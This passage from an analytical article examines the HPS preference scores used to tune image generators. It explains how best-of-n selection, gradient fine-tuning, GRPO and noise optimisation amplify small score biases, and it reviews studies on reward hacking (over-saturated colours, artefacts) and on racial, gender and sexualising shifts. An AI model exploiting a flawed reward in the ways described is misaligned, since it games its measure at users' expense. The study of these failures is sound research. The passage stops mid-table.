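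A model can make attractive pictures by default and still make flawed ones on request. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures scored about 12.1 on version 3 and Flux Dev's about 12.2, calculated from the published averages. When the models were prompted for flaws, Nano Banana's average fell by 9.4 points and Flux Dev's by 3.2. The ordinary pictures and the ones prompted for flaws were both scored against the original captions, so the larger fall means that Nano Banana changed its pictures far more.

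## How generators are optimised for the score, and how small differences grow

When developers use a preference score to select or alter a generator's output, they change the pictures people see. Whichever method they use, a small but consistent difference in score can become a large difference in what the generator depicts.

### Choosing the best image

The simplest method is to generate n images from one prompt with different starting noise, score them all and keep the highest. Suppose 60% of a generator's images for some prompt are vivid and 40% are muted, and that every vivid image scores 0.01 points higher than every muted one. With four images, the program keeps a muted one only if all four are muted, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. Vivid images therefore make up 97.4% of the images kept, up from 60% of those generated. A gap of five points would give the same result, because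 only the order of the scores matters.

Other differences between the images usually weaken this effect. Suppose scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and vivid images score 0.5 higher on average. Picking the higher-scoring of two images then raises the vivid share only to 67%.

*HPSv3* introduced a longer procedure called Chain-of-Human-Preference, which selects a generator and then an image. Four generators each make four images for the prompt, and the program keeps the generator with the highest average score. That generator then makes a batch of images. The program adds noise to the highest-scoring image, and the generator denoises it with the same prompt to make the next batch. After several rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring image from all the batches.

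In a test on 1,000 prompts, the average version 3 score in this second stage rose from 11.59 in the first round to 12.84 in the fourth, then stopped rising. In a user study on 100 prompts, people preferred the resulting images to those from the same procedure guided by ImageReward 87% of the time. But each round starts from the previous winner, and later rounds add less noise, so much of the winning image carries over, probably including the effect of any bias that helped it win.

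### "Weird image."

Wu and colleagues used version 1 to sort training examples. They grouped existing Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB by prompt and turned each group's scores into probabilities with softmax. The top image joined the preferred set if its probability was more than twice what an even split would give, so more than 50% in a group of four. They then reversed the sign of the scores and applied the same rule to find clearly bad images.

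For the four scores used earlier to explain version 1 (22, 21, 20 and 20), the first image has a probability of 61%, so it qualifies as preferred. With the signs reversed, the two lowest-scoring images get 40% each, so neither qualifies as bad. A very small bias can move an image past this threshold only if the image is already close to it.

The rule produced 37,572 preferred images and 21,108 non-preferred ones. Wu and colleagues added "Weird image." to the start of each non-preferred image's prompt, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on both sets and on the real images described earlier. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The generator learned to associate the phrase with the kind of image that version 1 scored poorly.

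When the tuned generator makes a picture, it uses "Weird image." as a negative prompt. Normally, a program using guidance estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. Here "Weird image." replaces the empty prompt, so each step moves the picture toward the user's request and away from what the generator has learned to associate with that phrase.

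Five people then compared the tuned and original generators on 100 prompts, judging which image better matched the prompt writer's intention. The tuned generator won the majority of votes on 72 prompts and the original on 28. (The paper's wording is "more than 3 votes", but the threshold must be at least three because the two figures add up to 100%.) The tuned generator had also trained on the attractive real images, and the user study didn't include the comparison model trained on those alone, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to version 1. The tuning helped most where the original picture had obvious faults.

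### Sending the score back through the generator

HPS is a neural network, so a program can calculate how the score would change if any pixel changed slightly. It can then trace that effect back through the generator to calculate how the score would change with each of the generator's weights. This set of sensitivities is called the gradient, and computing it this way is called back-propagation.

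Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) called their version of this method DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. In each training step, Stable Diffusion starts from a prompt and random noise and produces an image in 50 denoising steps. The reward model scores the image, and the program sends the gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps to a set of LoRA weights. It then adjusts those weights slightly to raise the score. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes AlignProp as also back-propagating the reward through the whole process.

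Sending the gradient back through fewer denoising steps works better. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew out of control over long chains of steps, and that using only the last step gave the best reward for the computing time. The generator applies the same LoRA weights at every step, so training them on the last step still changed the whole picture. ReFL, an earlier method that Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, stops at a random late step and scores a prediction of the finished image.

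Training on version 2 of HPS made pictures more colourful and less photographic. A generator trained on 45 prompts, each naming an animal, also drew other subjects in this style. In a larger run that used a mixture of HPS, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward, the generator sometimes added detail when the prompt asked for a simple style. But it almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the original generator did less than half the time.

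### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only the score, not its gradient. DDPO, a method from 2023, treats each denoising step as a decision. The generator includes some randomness at every step, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to high-scoring images. This is slower than using the gradient because the score alone doesn't show which pixels made one image score higher than another. Clark and colleagues raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster with DRaFT than with DDPO.

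Many newer systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which developers first used on language models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe how it works for flow-matching generators. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, eight in their experiments. A reward model scores them, and the program computes each image's advantage:

advantage = (image's score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

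Training then makes the steps behind images with positive advantages more likely and the steps behind the others less likely. A flow-matching generator normally produces the same picture from the same starting noise, so the program adds fresh noise during generation to vary the results. The program also limits how much each update can change the probabilities, and it can penalise moving away from the original generator.

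These methods often use HPS as a reward. According to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026), DanceGRPO used HPS version 2.1 with CLIP. AR-GRPO used the same pair plus two measures of quality and realism, and T2I-R1 combined HPS with an object detector and two other models. Flow-GRPO used PickScore instead.

Developers can tune video generators with an image score by applying it to individual frames, as InstructVideo (2023) did with version 2 of HPS. The average score of a set of frames doesn't depend on their order, so it can't detect implausible movement. Any bias the score has toward a particular look can also affect the video.

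### Changing only the starting noise

Noise optimisation leaves all the generator's weights alone. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, applied it to generators that turn noise into a picture in a single step, which avoids the problem of sending gradients through a long chain. For a prompt p and starting noise ε, the program makes an image G(ε, p), scores it and changes the noise:

new ε = ε + η × gradient of [K(ε) + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …]

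Each R is a reward model's score for the image, each λ is the weight given to that score, and η controls the size of the update. The standard version combines HPS version 2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP. It repeats the update 50 times, with momentum from earlier updates, and returns the image with the highest combined score. Each image takes 20 to 50 seconds.

The term K(ε) is there to keep the noise similar to what the generator encountered in training:

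K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

Here d is how many numbers the noise contains and ‖ε‖ is the noise vector's length. K is largest when the length is √(d − 1). A 512-pixel Stable Diffusion image starts from 16,384 numbers, so K is largest at a length of about 128, and nearly all random noise is already close to that length.

But K depends only on the length of the noise vector, and the picture's content depends mostly on the vector's direction. Noise that produces an old man and noise that produces a young woman can have equal values of K, so the rule does little to preserve the original mix of subjects, even though the generator itself hasn't changed. Abdel Magid and colleagues used this method when they found that most of the people labelled non-White became White.

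In a user study on about 1,000 prompts, people preferred ReNO's images to those from the unmodified SD-Turbo, a one-step generator, up to 77% of the time. When Eyring and colleagues left HPS out of the four scores ReNO optimises, the average HPS still rose from 26.6 to 31.0, and it rose for 94.7% of the images. If the model's temperature is 0.01, a gap of 4.4 points means a prediction that 99 people in 100 would prefer the new image. The images in the user study were optimised for all four scores, so their HPS probably rose at least as much. HPS therefore seems to exaggerate how much people liked the change.

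The optimised images also varied more. Across 50 noise samples per prompt, the average similarity between images fell from 0.770 to 0.712, as measured by the vision model DINO. This measure covers the whole picture, including layout and background, so the people shown could still have become more alike.

### How 60 to 40 becomes 99.6 to 0.4

When training includes a penalty for leaving the original generator, it's possible to calculate where it should end up. Suppose that for one prompt the original generator makes image x with probability p(x) and the tuned generator makes it with probability q(x). Training tries to maximise

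average score under q − β × KL(q, p)

KL is the measure of difference between probabilities that appeared in version 2's training loss, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Written out, the quantity to maximise is

Σ q(x) s(x) − β Σ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x))

where s(x) is the score of image x. At the best q, moving a little probability from one image to another can't help. That requires s(x) − β log(q(x) / p(x)) to have the same value for every image. Solving for q gives

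q(x) = p(x) × exp(s(x) / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If image A scores higher than image B by some gap, dividing the formula for A by the formula for B gives

new odds of A to B = old odds × exp(gap / β)

The same factor applies to two groups of images if their scores are spread in the same way, except that one group's scores are all higher by a fixed amount.

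Suppose the original generator makes 60 images in group A for every 40 in group B, the gap is 0.5, and β is 0.1. Multiplying the original odds of 1.5 by exp(5), which is about 148, gives new odds of about 223 to 1, so group A now makes up 99.6% of the output. The table shows the same calculation with other values.

| Score gap | Share of A with β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 65% | 80% |
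| 0.5 | 71% | 80% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 80% | 92% | 99.997% |

Under version 2's formula, a gap of 0.5 points predicts that 62 people in 100 would choose the image from group A. A mild majority preference can therefore determine nearly everything the generator makes. Even if group A made up only 5% of the original images, the same gap and penalty would raise its share to 89%.

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the score. If researchers use the cosine itself instead of multiplying it by 100, a gap of half a point becomes 0.005. With β still at 0.1, the share of group A would then rise only from 60% to 61%.

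The calculation also assumes that training reaches the best possible q and that the generator can represent it. Real training usually stops earlier, which would normally give a smaller shift. Methods such as best-of-n selection and ReNO don't use this penalty, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

The most questionable assumption is that the score gap between the groups is constant. Suppose every image in group A scores 28, while 90% of group B scores 27 and 10% scores 29. Group A's average is 0.8 higher, but with β at 0.1 and the same starting odds of 60 to 40, more than 99.9% of the optimised images come from group B, because its few best images outscore everything in group A. An audit that reports only average scores can therefore get the direction of the output shift wrong. To predict the shift, researchers need to know which group has the highest-scoring images, and only an optimisation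 experiment can show what a real generator does.

### When nearly equal scores count as large differences

GRPO amplifies small differences in another way, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group. Take four images with bare HPS scores of 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284. The mean is 0.2825 and the standard deviation is 0.00112 (dividing by four, not three, when averaging the squared differences). The advantages are

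−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34

Scores forty times further apart, such as 0.22, 0.26, 0.30 and 0.34, give exactly the same advantages, so the training signal is equally strong for both groups. Yet version 2 predicts that at most 57 people in 100 would choose the best image over the worst in the first group. In the second, it predicts near unanimity even between images with adjacent scores.

As with benchmark averages, random errors partly cancel over many groups, but a consistent bias doesn't. Suppose a group has four vivid images scoring 0.281 and four muted ones scoring 0.280. Each vivid image gets an advantage of 1 and each muted image gets −1, however small the gap. The more alike the images are in quality, the larger the bias's share of the training signal.

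Wang and colleagues call this effect an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking. They trained FLUX.1-dev with HPS version 2 as the reward. The score kept rising, but at around step 160 the pictures' colours became extremely saturated. Their alternative, Pref-GRPO, has a vision-language model compare every pair of images in a group, and replaces each image's score with the share of comparisons it wins. The table gives results for four versions of the generator. The first three columns measure prompt fidelity, and the last three are learned scores for quality or preference.

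| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | PickScore | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS version 2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPS version 2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Training on HPS alone lowered prompt fidelity on all three benchmarks. On UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks specific details in images from 600 prompts, the score for following the requested style fell the most, from 83.9 to 75.2. But all three learned scores rose, although none of them was the training reward. Developers who checked the generator with PickScore or ImageReward would have concluded that it had improved.

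These results support the claim that optimising for HPS can damage a generator, but they are weaker evidence that dividing by the standard deviation causes the damage, because Pref-GRPO also divides by it. When four images have a clear order, they win 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 of their comparisons, and normalising these shares gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 again. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are more spread out than scores, but the division removes that extra spread.

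Win rates reduce the influence of an unusually high score. If the fourth image scored 0.300 instead of 0.284, its ordinary advantage would be 1.72, but its win-rate advantage would stay at 1.34. This might make a generator less likely to learn an extreme feature that one image happens to have.

Wang and colleagues tested win rates separately, using another reward model, UnifiedReward. Training directly on its scores had made the pictures unnaturally dark. Converting the scores to win rates reduced the darkening and slightly raised the UniGenBench result, from 63.62 to 64.32. Switching to the model that compares pairs directly raised it to 69.46, so most of the gain on this benchmark came from changing the reward model.

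### Better scores, worse pictures

Researchers knew about reward hacking before GRPO became popular. In 2024 Kim and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a reward that matched human judgement poorly led to over-optimisation, and they proposed a correction called TextNorm.

Hong and colleagues made a more systematic study with Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from a sequence of image tokens instead of removing noise. They trained its one-billion-parameter version with different rewards: HPS, an object detector called Grounding DINO, both together, and ORM, a vision-language model that checks whether the image matches the prompt. They tracked other measures throughout.

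Training on HPS raised both HPS and the LAION aesthetic score, but lowered measures of whether the right objects were present. After about 1,200 of the planned 3,000 steps, the measurements began to collapse. The pictures had striking colours and busy backgrounds, and many were over-saturated. Training on the object detector or ORM produced plainer scenes with centred objects and lowered the aesthetic measures. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier results, but the colours still looked unnatural.

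All four set-ups produced structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why training hadn't removed these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artefacts, and checked which one each reward model scored higher.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Image with artefacts higher |
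|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS was right on 53% of the 202 pairs, which can't be distinguished from chance. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it gave the clean image 22.72 and the image with artefacts 28.96. This is a serious weakness, because Wu and colleagues created version 1 partly in response to awkward limbs in generated people. Hong and colleagues chose the pairs to test artefacts from modern generators, so the result doesn't mean that HPS ignores anatomy in general. But a reward model needs to detect these artefacts to prevent them.

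The supplement to *HPSv3* reports another kind of reward hacking. Its researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 iterations with DanceGRPO, using a different score as the reward each time. With version 2, the generator often added meaningless accessories, unrequested objects and decorative spots of light. With version 3, it did this less often, and the colours looked more natural. The evidence is a selection of pictures from version 3's developers, with no count of artefacts or blind comparison.

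Some researchers have suggested that gradient-based methods such as DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use direct information about how to raise the score. Results from Wang's and Hong's teams show that reinforcement learning doesn't prevent reward hacking. Clark and colleagues saw a DRaFT generator collapse into making almost the same picture repeatedly, but they were using the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward, not HPS.

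Optimising for HPS doesn't always make pictures less realistic. Hong and colleagues tested two sizes of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require world knowledge. GPT-4o scored the images, and higher scores are better.

| Generator | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Janus-Pro 1B trained on HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
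| Janus-Pro 7B | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro 7B trained on HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

HPS training improved the small model on all three measures. It made the large model's pictures more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt, possibly because the small model had more obvious faults that HPS could detect, while the large model could raise its score mainly by exaggerating colour and style. If that is right, the same reward becomes riskier as generators improve, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

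## Race and gender in the scores and in the optimised images

Two research groups have measured whether HPS favours people of a particular race or gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS gives images of White people the highest scores, while *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that version 2 gives them the lowest. Each group also optimised a generator's output for HPS and counted who appeared in the resulting images, and their counts also conflict.

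### Matched images and a regression

Abdel Magid and colleagues used three existing collections of matched images meant to differ only in traits such as race or gender. CausalFace contains synthetic faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals shows people in various occupations, and PAIRS shows them in various jobs and settings. The team scored the images against prompts such as "A photo of a trustworthy person" or "A photo of a nurse". Many of the adjectives in the prompts came from psychological research on stereotypes, which sorts judgements of people by dimensions such as warmth, competence and status.

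The researchers rescaled each model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each model, collection and prompt, they then fitted a linear regression:

score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

β₂ measures the gap between images of women and images of men. If it is −0.5 for the prompt "pilot", the women's images score half a standard deviation lower. β₁ measures the gap by race. β₃ measures the effect of a particular combination of race and gender, for example if Black women score lower than the separate effects of race and gender would predict. If the images were perfectly matched and the score ignored race and gender, all three would be close to zero.

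The team treated a coefficient as evidence of bias if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They ran this test for many combinations of model, collection and prompt, so even an unbiased model would appear biased in about one test in 20. The overall pattern is therefore better evidence than any single coefficient.

### White people first, even for "dishonest"

The researchers also ranked the images in each matched set by score and averaged the ranks for each race. Under both HPS and ImageReward, images of White people ranked highest and images of Asian people lowest, and White men ranked above White women. The order was consistent across collections and prompts, including unflattering prompts such as "dishonest".

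HPS seems to have a racial preference that doesn't depend on the prompt. If it had simply learned to associate White people with good qualities, it should rank them high for "honest" and low for "dishonest". VQAScore, which measures how confidently a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked if an image shows the text, did roughly that. HPS's separate text and image encoders make such a preference easy to learn, as with the richly coloured photographs discussed earlier. But they can't be the only cause, since ImageReward processes the text and image together and has the same preference.

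Ranks don't show the size of a preference. An image of a White person that wins by 0.01 points counts as much as one that wins by 3 points. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that the size of the gaps varied while the order stayed consistent, but they don't convert the gaps into points of HPS, so it isn't clear whether the model predicts that 51 or 70 people in 100 would choose the image of the White person. But even a tiny gap can matter when a program keeps only the highest-scoring image.

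The sets are also imperfectly matched, and the researchers acknowledge that some images differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details. More seriously, the software that made the images may have drawn some groups better than others, in which case a lower score would reflect a real technical fault. Differences like earrings are unlikely to produce the same order in three separate collections, but a weakness shared by many image generators could. However, CLIP generally ranked Black people last on the same images, while HPS ranked Asian people last. Poor image quality could explain both orders only if the two models were sensitive to different faults. Human ratings of technical quality for each group would help to test this explanation.

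### Scores that follow the labour market

Occupations produced the largest gender gaps. On average across the reward models, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the biggest gender gaps named an occupation, as did 23.4 of the 30 with the biggest combined effects of race and gender. The gaps were especially large for CausalFace and smaller for SocialCounterfactuals, probably because CausalFace images show only a face, without a uniform or cockpit that would help a model score the image against a prompt like "pilot".

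Abdel Magid and colleagues compared these gaps with employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The models tended to give higher scores to whichever gender made up most of an occupation's workers. However, they scored men higher for a substantial number of occupations with mostly female workers, and did not score women higher for occupations with mostly male workers.

Part of this may be defensible, because an accurate preference score should favour women for "nurse" if people who ask for a picture of a nurse usually choose one of a woman. However, the study compared the scores with employment figures and not with people's choices, so it can't show that the models predict preferences correctly. Even if they do, maximising a score that follows real proportions doesn't reproduce those proportions. If women always score slightly higher for some job, keeping the best of several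 images can remove nearly all the men, as it did with the muted pictures in the earlier example.

### The opposite order in a second study

Cai and colleagues studied video generators, but they began by testing the image scores used to tune them. They had the generator FLUX make pictures of people doing 42 everyday things, such as baking or riding, with 100 images for each description. To test for an ethnic preference, they generated images from prompts like "An East Asian person is baking" followed by a description of the scene. They then scored these images against the same prompt without the ethnicity. Finally, they standardised the scores, averaged them for each group and used softmax to turn the averages into shares. With seven groups, a model without a preference would give each one 14.3%. These are the shares in percent, calculated from the published deviations:

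| Group | CLIP | HPS version 2 | HPS version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 16.1 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| Black | 14.3 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Latino | 14.2 | 16.7 | 18.1 |
| East Asian | 15.7 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Southeast Asian | 15.2 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Indian | 11.3 | 15.0 | 13.5 |
| Middle Eastern | 13.2 | 17.4 | 16.4 |

White people rank first under CLIP and last under version 2, where the gap between the highest and lowest groups is about half a standard deviation of the score. Under version 2.1, Black people rank last and White people second from last.

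A difference in versions can't by itself explain the disagreement. Abdel Magid and colleagues call their model only "HPS" and cite the version 2 paper, so they may have used version 2 or 2.1. But neither version favours White people in Cai's test.

The images are a more likely reason. Cai's team didn't use matched sets, and averaging 100 pictures removes random differences between groups but not consistent ones. If FLUX adds patterned clothes or a more ornate kitchen for "Middle Eastern", for example, HPS may be rewarding those details. The prompts also differed. Abdel Magid's team used short descriptions of a person, often with images where a face fills most of the frame, while Cai's prompts described a whole scene, in which the person's appearance matters less.

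Matched sets isolate the effect of race better, so Abdel Magid's result is stronger evidence about how HPS responds to faces. But Cai's result shows that other differences between pictures can outweigh any advantage White faces have in HPS, and those differences are also present when people use a real generator. Scoring both sets of images with the same version of HPS and the same kinds of prompt would show which explanation is right.

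The two versions of HPS differ sharply on gender. Cai and colleagues used prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender, and compared the scores of images showing men and women. Version 2 scored men higher in every ethnic group, by 0.60 standard deviations on average. Version 2.1 scored women 0.10 standard deviations higher, which wasn't significantly different from CLIP's preference for women of 0.07. Version 2's preference for men is consistent with Abdel Magid's finding that HPS ranks White men above White women.

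### Does the preference come from the annotators?

Cai and colleagues also looked for these preferences in the training data. They used language and vision-language models to label the people in HPDv2, and kept 28,783 comparisons that showed one of their 42 activities. For 26 activities, they had pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. In 18 of these, the contractors preferred the image of the man more often.

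This fits version 2's preference for men, but it is weak evidence. A fair coin would give 18 or more heads in 26 tosses about 4% of the time. The count also doesn't account for how many comparisons each activity had or how large the majority was. In Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training set, users favoured women in 11 of 18 activities, and a fair coin would give 11 or more heads in 18 tosses about 24% of the time. The pairs also weren't matched, so a man's picture may have won because it was better drawn.

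The evidence on ethnicity is weaker still. The paper reports a strong preference for White people in HPDv2 because they account for 43.3% of the ethnicity labels. But that share shows that the contractors preferred White people only if White people were less common among the images they rejected. If training on HPDv2 had taught the model to favour White people, their share should also have risen from CLIP's 16.1%, but it fell to 10.1%.

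### A measure of spread without direction

*MJ-Bench* tested version 2.1 for bias in another way, using pictures of people edited to vary age, race, gender, nationality and religion. Each model scored the pictures against 80 occupations and 60 fields of study. Its developers held that an unbiased judge should give every version the same score.

The main measure is the share of image pairs whose scores differ by less than a set threshold. Version 2.1 got 55.0%, close to CLIP's 57.4% and better than ImageReward's 40.9% or PickScore's 31.0%. The measure doesn't show which groups scored higher, so it can't help decide between Abdel Magid's result and Cai's. It also favours models that barely respond to images, since a model that gave every image the same score would get 100%. BLIP got 68.7%, but with near-ties counted as errors, it was right on only 7.5% of the benchmark's pairs comparing a clean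 image with a distorted or blurred one.

The other two measures are harder to interpret:

normalised dispersion score = 1 − (standard deviation / mean)

equality score = 1 − Gini coefficient

Economists often use the Gini coefficient to measure income inequality. Version 2.1 scored 77.9 on the first measure and 87.6 on the second, again close to CLIP. Both formulas divide by the mean score, but the developers first rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1. On that scale the mean can be negative or close to zero, and dividing by a mean near zero can make a modest spread look very large.

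The developers also tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the judgements of six models, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on pairs of images with one marked as better. People then ranked the six tuned generators on bias. The one tuned with HPS version 2.1 was second best, with an average rank of 2.21, behind the one tuned with GPT-4o, at 2.10. The comparison didn't include the original generator, so it doesn't show whether tuning with HPS made bias better or worse.

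### Finding the noise for a Black female doctor

When a prompt doesn't mention race or gender, random starting noise produces very few images of people from some groups. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore had to search for noise that produced people from different groups before they could test the effects of optimisation.

The search covered four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations, or 120 combinations. For each one, the team had FLUX make three reference pictures from a full description, such as "photo of a Black female doctor working in a hospital". They then adjusted the starting noise of a second generator to reduce this loss:

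loss = [1 − cos(image, references)] + α × {average of [1 − cos(image, wanted text)] + average of [1 + cos(image, unwanted text)]}

The cosines compare CLIP vectors, and α sets the weight of the text. The wanted texts included "Black female doctor", and the unwanted ones included the opposite gender and "two people". Minimising the loss moves the picture toward the references and away from the unwanted descriptions.

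Searching directly with the prompt "photo of a doctor" often failed, so the researchers ran 200 steps with the gender in the prompt, then 200 without it. The search still didn't always reach the intended group, and the groups had different numbers of images.

From these starting points, the team optimised the noise with ReNO, using one reward at a time, on three one-step generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a fast version of PixArt-α. They ran it for 100 steps, twice the standard number, and labelled the person's race and gender before and after.

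The labels came from the Chicago Face Database, a collection of portraits of people who reported their own race and gender. The researchers averaged the CLIP vectors of the portraits in each of eight groups, such as Latino women, to get one reference vector per group. A generated image received the label of the group whose reference vector was closest.

Of the images initially labelled non-White, 89.2% were labelled White after optimisation with HPS, compared with 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. For images initially labelled Black, the share was more than 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. Images initially labelled White nearly always kept that label. The largest gender changes the paper reports came from rewards other than HPS. Of the images initially labelled female, more than 39% were labelled male after optimisation with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

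### Would they have turned White anyway?

Disturbing noise found by such a search might bring back the generator's default whatever the reward, but CLIP's much smaller effect suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. If the whole 36.2% under CLIP came from the generator returning to its default, and HPS disturbed the noise by the same amount, HPS would still have to account for the other 53 percentage points. The assumption that both rewards disturbed the noise equally is the weak part of this argument. The settings gave HPS a weight of 5 and CLIP a weight of 0.01, presumably to compensate for differences in the models' output scales, and the program also limits the size of each gradient. But the paper doesn't report how far each reward moved the noise, so HPS may have moved it further.

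As a better test, the researchers reversed the sign of the reward, so that the same procedure looked for images with a low score. Black, Latino and Asian people mostly kept their labels, and with HPS and ImageReward some of the other images changed to Black. If any disturbance were enough to bring back the White default, these images should also have turned White, so the direction of the change depends on the direction of the reward.

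This is the strongest evidence in the study that HPS itself causes much of the shift. But lowering a preference score probably also makes images darker and uglier, and a classifier may be more likely to label a person in a dark image as Black. A cleaner control would move the noise the same distance in a random direction.

The researchers included a baseline reward that hadn't learned from any images. It measures only the amount of very fine detail, using the same mathematics as JPEG compression. Any change in the race of the people depicted under this reward would therefore have to come mainly from the generator. The paper's written discussion of race doesn't compare HPS with this baseline. The paper also describes the baseline inconsistently. The main text says it adds fine detail, but the formula in the appendix rewards removing it.

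Together, these tests make it unlikely that the generator's default explains most of the 89.2%, but they don't show how much of it comes from HPS.

### Counting race with CLIP

The classifier might also inflate the count. HPS and the classifier are both based on CLIP, so raising the HPS could move an image's CLIP vector toward the White reference without changing how a person would describe the face. Some of the starting labels may also be wrong, because the noise search used CLIP to match each image to its intended group, and an image could match under CLIP without looking like a member of that group to people.

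Two results are evidence against this being the main explanation. ImageReward, which is built on BLIP rather than CLIP, still turned 76.1% of the non-White images White. Plain CLIP, which should have the most in common with the classifier, had a much smaller effect than HPS.

The result is also large enough to leave a lot of room for classifier error. If only 50% of the people had really come to look White, the classifier would have to label 78% of the images that still showed non-White people as White to reach 89.2%. That is possible if optimisation consistently brightens faces, but it would require a very poor classifier. The researchers considered classifying people by skin tone but rejected this because lighting affected the result too much. CLIP vectors may also be sensitive to lighting.

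The paper doesn't report how often people agreed with the classifier's labels. The classifier had to assign everyone one of four races, so it gave anyone who looked Indian or Middle Eastern the nearest label. The researchers say that they measured perceived similarity to groups of real people, and that an artificial person has no race to identify. That description is sensible, but the 89.2% would be much easier to trust if human viewers had checked the labels.

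### Sexualised images of women

Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested whether optimisation sexualises people. Here the prompts did specify gender, and often race, along with an ordinary activity, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". The team measured the change in two ways. A classifier sorted each image into four levels, from neutral to high, according to how unsuitable it was for a workplace (NSFW, or "not safe for work"), and the researchers counted anything above neutral as NSFW. They also calculated skin exposure:

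skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothing + hair)

Each term is the area of the image covered by what it names. The face counts only towards the total, because otherwise a close-up portrait would be measured as a picture of someone undressed.

Optimising for PickScore had the worst effect. It raised the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and it increased skin exposure 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some examples, optimisation removed a clothed woman's clothes or put her in a sexualised pose, although the prompt asked for neither. ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor produced similar gender gaps in NSFW rate on SD-Turbo. The paper doesn't single out HPS for this effect.

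The training data may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues filtered sexual content out of HPDv2, while an earlier study had found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic. But nobody has tested this explanation by retraining PickScore on filtered data.

HPS doesn't reliably penalise nudity either. *MJ-Bench* includes pairs of a nude picture and a copy in which an editing model covered the person. HPS version 2.1 chose the covered copy in only 1.1% of the obvious cases and 0.6% of the subtle ones, compared with 20.8% and 16.6% for CLIP. PickScore was almost as low, at 3.1% and 2.1%.

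These percentages look worse than they are, partly because the benchmark seems to count near-ties as errors here. When its developers left near-ties out, version 2.1's accuracy on all the safety pairs, which include violent and disgusting images, rose from 18.8% to 41.3%. The captions may also have described the nudity, in which case the covered copy fit the prompt less well. The editing could have left visible damage too.

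After the tuning experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5, people also ranked the six generators on safety. The one tuned with HPS version 2.1 had the worst average rank, 2.39, but the next worst was close, at 2.35. The one tuned with Gemini Ultra had the best, 1.64. The poor result for HPS isn't surprising, because it was the only one of the six judges that couldn't take an instruction to look for unsafe content.

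### Video generators tuned with HPS

Cai and colleagues tested whether the preferences they had measured in the scores carried over to generated videos. They tuned copies of a fast version of the video generator VideoCrafter-2 with different rewards. They then labelled the gender and ethnicity of the people in the videos by majority vote of three vision-language models. In a sample of 400 videos, human judges agreed with 99.0% of the gender labels and 83.3% of the ethnicity labels.

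The table shows each reward's preference and the people who appear in the videos after tuning. The gender column comes from prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender, and the last column comes from prompts that asked only for "a person". The percentages are calculated from the published scores.

| Reward used for tuning | Score gap, men minus women (standard deviations) | Men in videos | White people in videos |
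|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 89% |
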